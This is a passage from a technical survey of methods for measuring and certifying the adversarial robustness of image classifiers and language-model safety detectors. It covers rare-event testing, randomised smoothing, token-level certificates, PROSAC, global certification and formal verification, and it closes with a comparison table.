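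A variant of this method works as a hypothesis test. It keeps N perturbations and, in each round, replaces the one with the highest margin with a slightly changed copy of another, accepting the copy only if its margin is lower than that of the one removed. In the ideal case, the number of rounds before all N are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N × ln(1/p). A tester can therefore conclude that p is below a tolerance if not all N are failures after a set number of rounds. For N = 100, a tolerance of one in a million and 95% confidence, that number is about 1,440. With ten small changes per round, the test takes about 14,500 runs, compared with about three million for the zero-failure test.

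Both versions need a margin, which an outside tester often can't get because only the final answer is visible. They can also miss a small, isolated group of failures if no path of small changes leads to it. Ray and Thakkar add that methods for rare events typically report a point estimate or an interval that is only approximately valid, which is not enough for a certificate. For the same reason, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did not use a method by Webb and others for estimating a classifier's failure rate under noise. They accepted that it was more efficient than plain sampling, but it seemed to lack formal guarantees.

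### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the system so that we can use random draws to prove something about the worst case. Cohen and colleagues take any image classifier, add Gaussian noise (random changes that follow a bell curve) to many copies of the image, and return the classifier's most common answer. This procedure is the smoothed classifier. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation, σ.

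Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the probability of the second most common answer. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change if an attacker alters the image by less than the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the proof runs as follows:

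1. An attacker shifts the image by some amount d, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. Many classifiers could have the observed p_A. The one that suffers most from the shift has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the direction of the shift.
3. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.
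4. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the majority answer stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

To certify an image, the procedure draws 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 new copies to calculate a 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A. It sets p_B to one minus that bound and abstains if the bound is not above one half. When all n copies get the same answer, the bound is α^(1/n) with α = 0.001, which is the zero-failure formula again. The largest certifiable radius is then 1.50σ with 100 draws, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000.

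The certified radius therefore tends to rise with more draws, because it is a lower bound that moves up towards the true radius, which depends on the fixed p_A. Worst-of-k accuracy falls with more draws, so a manufacturer benefits from fewer draws under that measure and from more under the certified radius. If σ is 0.25 and the tester draws only 100 copies, no radius above 0.375 can be certified, so every image fails a requirement of 0.5, and a manufacturer that wants to pass has to pay for more draws.

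In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how much the certified radius shrinks when fewer samples are drawn. They used the image classifiers from the 2019 paper and the same 99.9% confidence. The table shows the average certified radius for ImageNet photos.

| Noise σ | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
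|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

Seferis and colleagues report that the radius shrinks by about 20% with 10 to 100 times fewer draws, but the loss depends on the starting number. Going from 10,000 draws to 1,000 reduced the radius by between 18% and 30% on ImageNet, and by between 13% and 19% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Going from 10,000 to 100 reduced it by about half. Their approximate formula predicts a loss of only about 15% between 100,000 and 1,000 draws, because the radius has almost stopped growing by 10,000. A regulator could use such a formula to set a sensible minimum number of draws, and a manufacturer that used too few would get a smaller radius but not a false pass.

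Unlike a test with random typos, the guarantee covers attacks as well as accidents. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the manufacturer has to sell that version, which runs the original many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies of each image, the smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and abstained on 12% of images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

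More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the best classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy was 12% and its ordinary accuracy was 44%. Even a radius of 1 is small, since it only allows an attacker to change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Distance in pixel values also doesn't apply to paraphrases.

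### Certificates for language models

For text, researchers measure the size of an attack by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors, which are language models that flag harmful requests. The method randomly masks or replaces some tokens in a request, runs the detector on many such copies and averages its verdicts. The certified radius is the number of tokens an attacker could replace while the average stays above a fixed threshold.

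If an attacker changes d tokens and the smoothing masks each token with probability β, all d changed tokens are hidden with probability β^d. The detector then receives the same text as before the attack. If we assume that it fails in all other cases, the average after the attack is at least p_A − (1 − β^d), where p_A is the average before it.

Chen and colleagues drew a million copies of each of 50 harmful requests and calculated a lower bound on p_A at 99% confidence. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens when they replaced tokens at random. The 99% confidence applies to each request separately, with no correction for testing 50.

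In the best case, where the detector flags every copy, their masking formula with β = 0.1 gives a radius of four tokens with a million or 100,000 draws, and three tokens with 10,000. Reducing the draws from a million to 10,000 lowered the measured radius, averaged over six configurations, from 1.64 to 1.39 for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for random replacement. They recalculated these values from the stored success rates without drawing new copies.

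The detection threshold matters far more than the number of draws. A request counted as harmful if the detector flagged, on average, at least 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero. They had calibrated the threshold on ordinary, harmless requests, but they note that this does not independently estimate the detector's false alarm rate. A rule that sets a minimum radius would therefore also have to limit false alarms, because otherwise a manufacturer could comply with a detector that flags almost everything.

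A radius in tokens also has a natural limit, because a request may stop being harmful once an attacker has replaced its key words. Chen and colleagues estimated from their own annotations that the meaning of these requests could survive any change of about 2.1 tokens on average. With a much larger radius, the detector would keep flagging requests that are no longer harmful.

### Guarantees about the whole range of inputs

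A certified radius applies to one input. Two other methods use a random sample of inputs to support a claim about all the inputs a system might receive.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets a limit on the share of inputs on which a particular attack succeeds. Its test classifies a model as safe only if the chance of doing so wrongly is at most 5%. It relies on a p-value, which is small when the observed success rate would be unlikely for a model over the limit. An attack usually has settings, such as the number of steps it takes, so the test uses the largest p-value across all combinations of settings. Trying every combination would take too long, so a search algorithm looks for the largest p-value.

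Feng and colleagues tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 images, with a 10% limit on the attack's success rate. By their formula, a model passes if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 images under the most damaging settings. With more images, the limit stays at 10% and the cutoff moves closer to it, so the guard band between them shrinks.

The guarantee covers only the attack that the tester chose, at a fixed strength. Adding settings to the list can only raise the highest success rate, so the list acts somewhat like k, and a rule would have to fix it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test limits wrong passes but not wrong rejections, so it can be too strict.

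Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, study how often a small change to an input can alter an answer that a classifier gives with high confidence. Their method takes a random sample of inputs and uses a separate tool to estimate the distance from each one to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If no sampled input has both confidence above a chosen level and a distance below a chosen threshold, then with high probability such inputs are rare in the whole population.

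The number of inputs needed does not depend on the size of the network, the number of possible answers or the type of input. One sample covers every combination of certainty and distance at once, except for levels of certainty that are too rare in the sample. Covering them all takes more inputs than testing a single combination chosen in advance, for which the zero-failure formula would be enough. Because the test allows no failures, drawing more inputs than required makes the system less likely to pass.

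The weak point is the tool that measures the distance to the nearest mistake. An attack algorithm may miss a closer mistake, so the guarantee depends on how well the attack finds the closest one. A tool that uses formal proof is exact but slow. Both this method and PROSAC assume that the sample represents the inputs the system will receive in use. Blohm and colleagues show how to adjust their guarantee if it does not, provided the tester can put a limit on the difference between the sample and those inputs.

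### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically, without sampling, that no change within a given distance can alter the network's answer. Its target is the true worst case over that region, so the result has no k and no confidence level.

Exact methods take too much computing time for large networks. Weng and colleagues note that finding the smallest change that fools a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Large language models have billions of parameters, but according to Blohm and colleagues, methods that verify robustness over all inputs work only for networks with up to a few hundred.

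Faster methods bound the network's margin above and below with linear functions of the input, then check whether the lower bound can reach zero. If it can't, the input is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the input may still be safe.

Weng and colleagues use the same two lines to calculate the probability of a failure under random noise without sampling. The calculation takes almost no extra time because the lines are simple functions. Compared with a guarantee against every change, accepting a 0.01% risk of failure increased the distance they could certify by up to 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones. Even the large networks classified small images, and the method needs the network's internal parameters, which an outside tester may not have.

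For a short list of perturbations, a full search like Engstrom and colleagues' gives the same certainty, provided the system's answers are not random.

### The measures side by side

Worst-of-k accuracy is in the first row for comparison.

| Measure | Target | Effect of more samples | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-k accuracy | Share of inputs right on k draws | The target falls | k runs per input | Has no fixed meaning unless the rule states k |
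| Average robustness | Share of perturbations handled correctly | A more precise estimate | Few runs per input | Hides which inputs fail |
| Tolerance-based robustness | Share of inputs with p ≤ τ | The score rises towards the target, if the test allows some failures | 59 to 311 runs per input at τ = 5%, more for smaller tolerances | Someone must justify τ |
| Multilevel splitting | Failure probability of one input | A more precise estimate | Thousands of runs per input, even for very rare failures | Needs a margin and can miss isolated failures |
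| Certified radius | Distance within which the answer cannot change | The radius tends to rise towards its true value | 1,000 to 1,000,000 runs per input | Covers only the smoothed system and one kind of distance |
| Risk limit for a named attack | Share of inputs on which the attack succeeds | A narrower margin around the limit | A full attack on each input, under many settings | Does not cover other attacks |
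| Global certification by sampling | Share of confident answers that are easy to change | A tighter limit on that share, if no such answer turns up | One distance calculation per input | Only as reliable as the tool that measures distance |
| Formal verification | Every change within a region | Uses no samples | Computing time that grows steeply with the size of the network | Practical only for small networks and simple changes |
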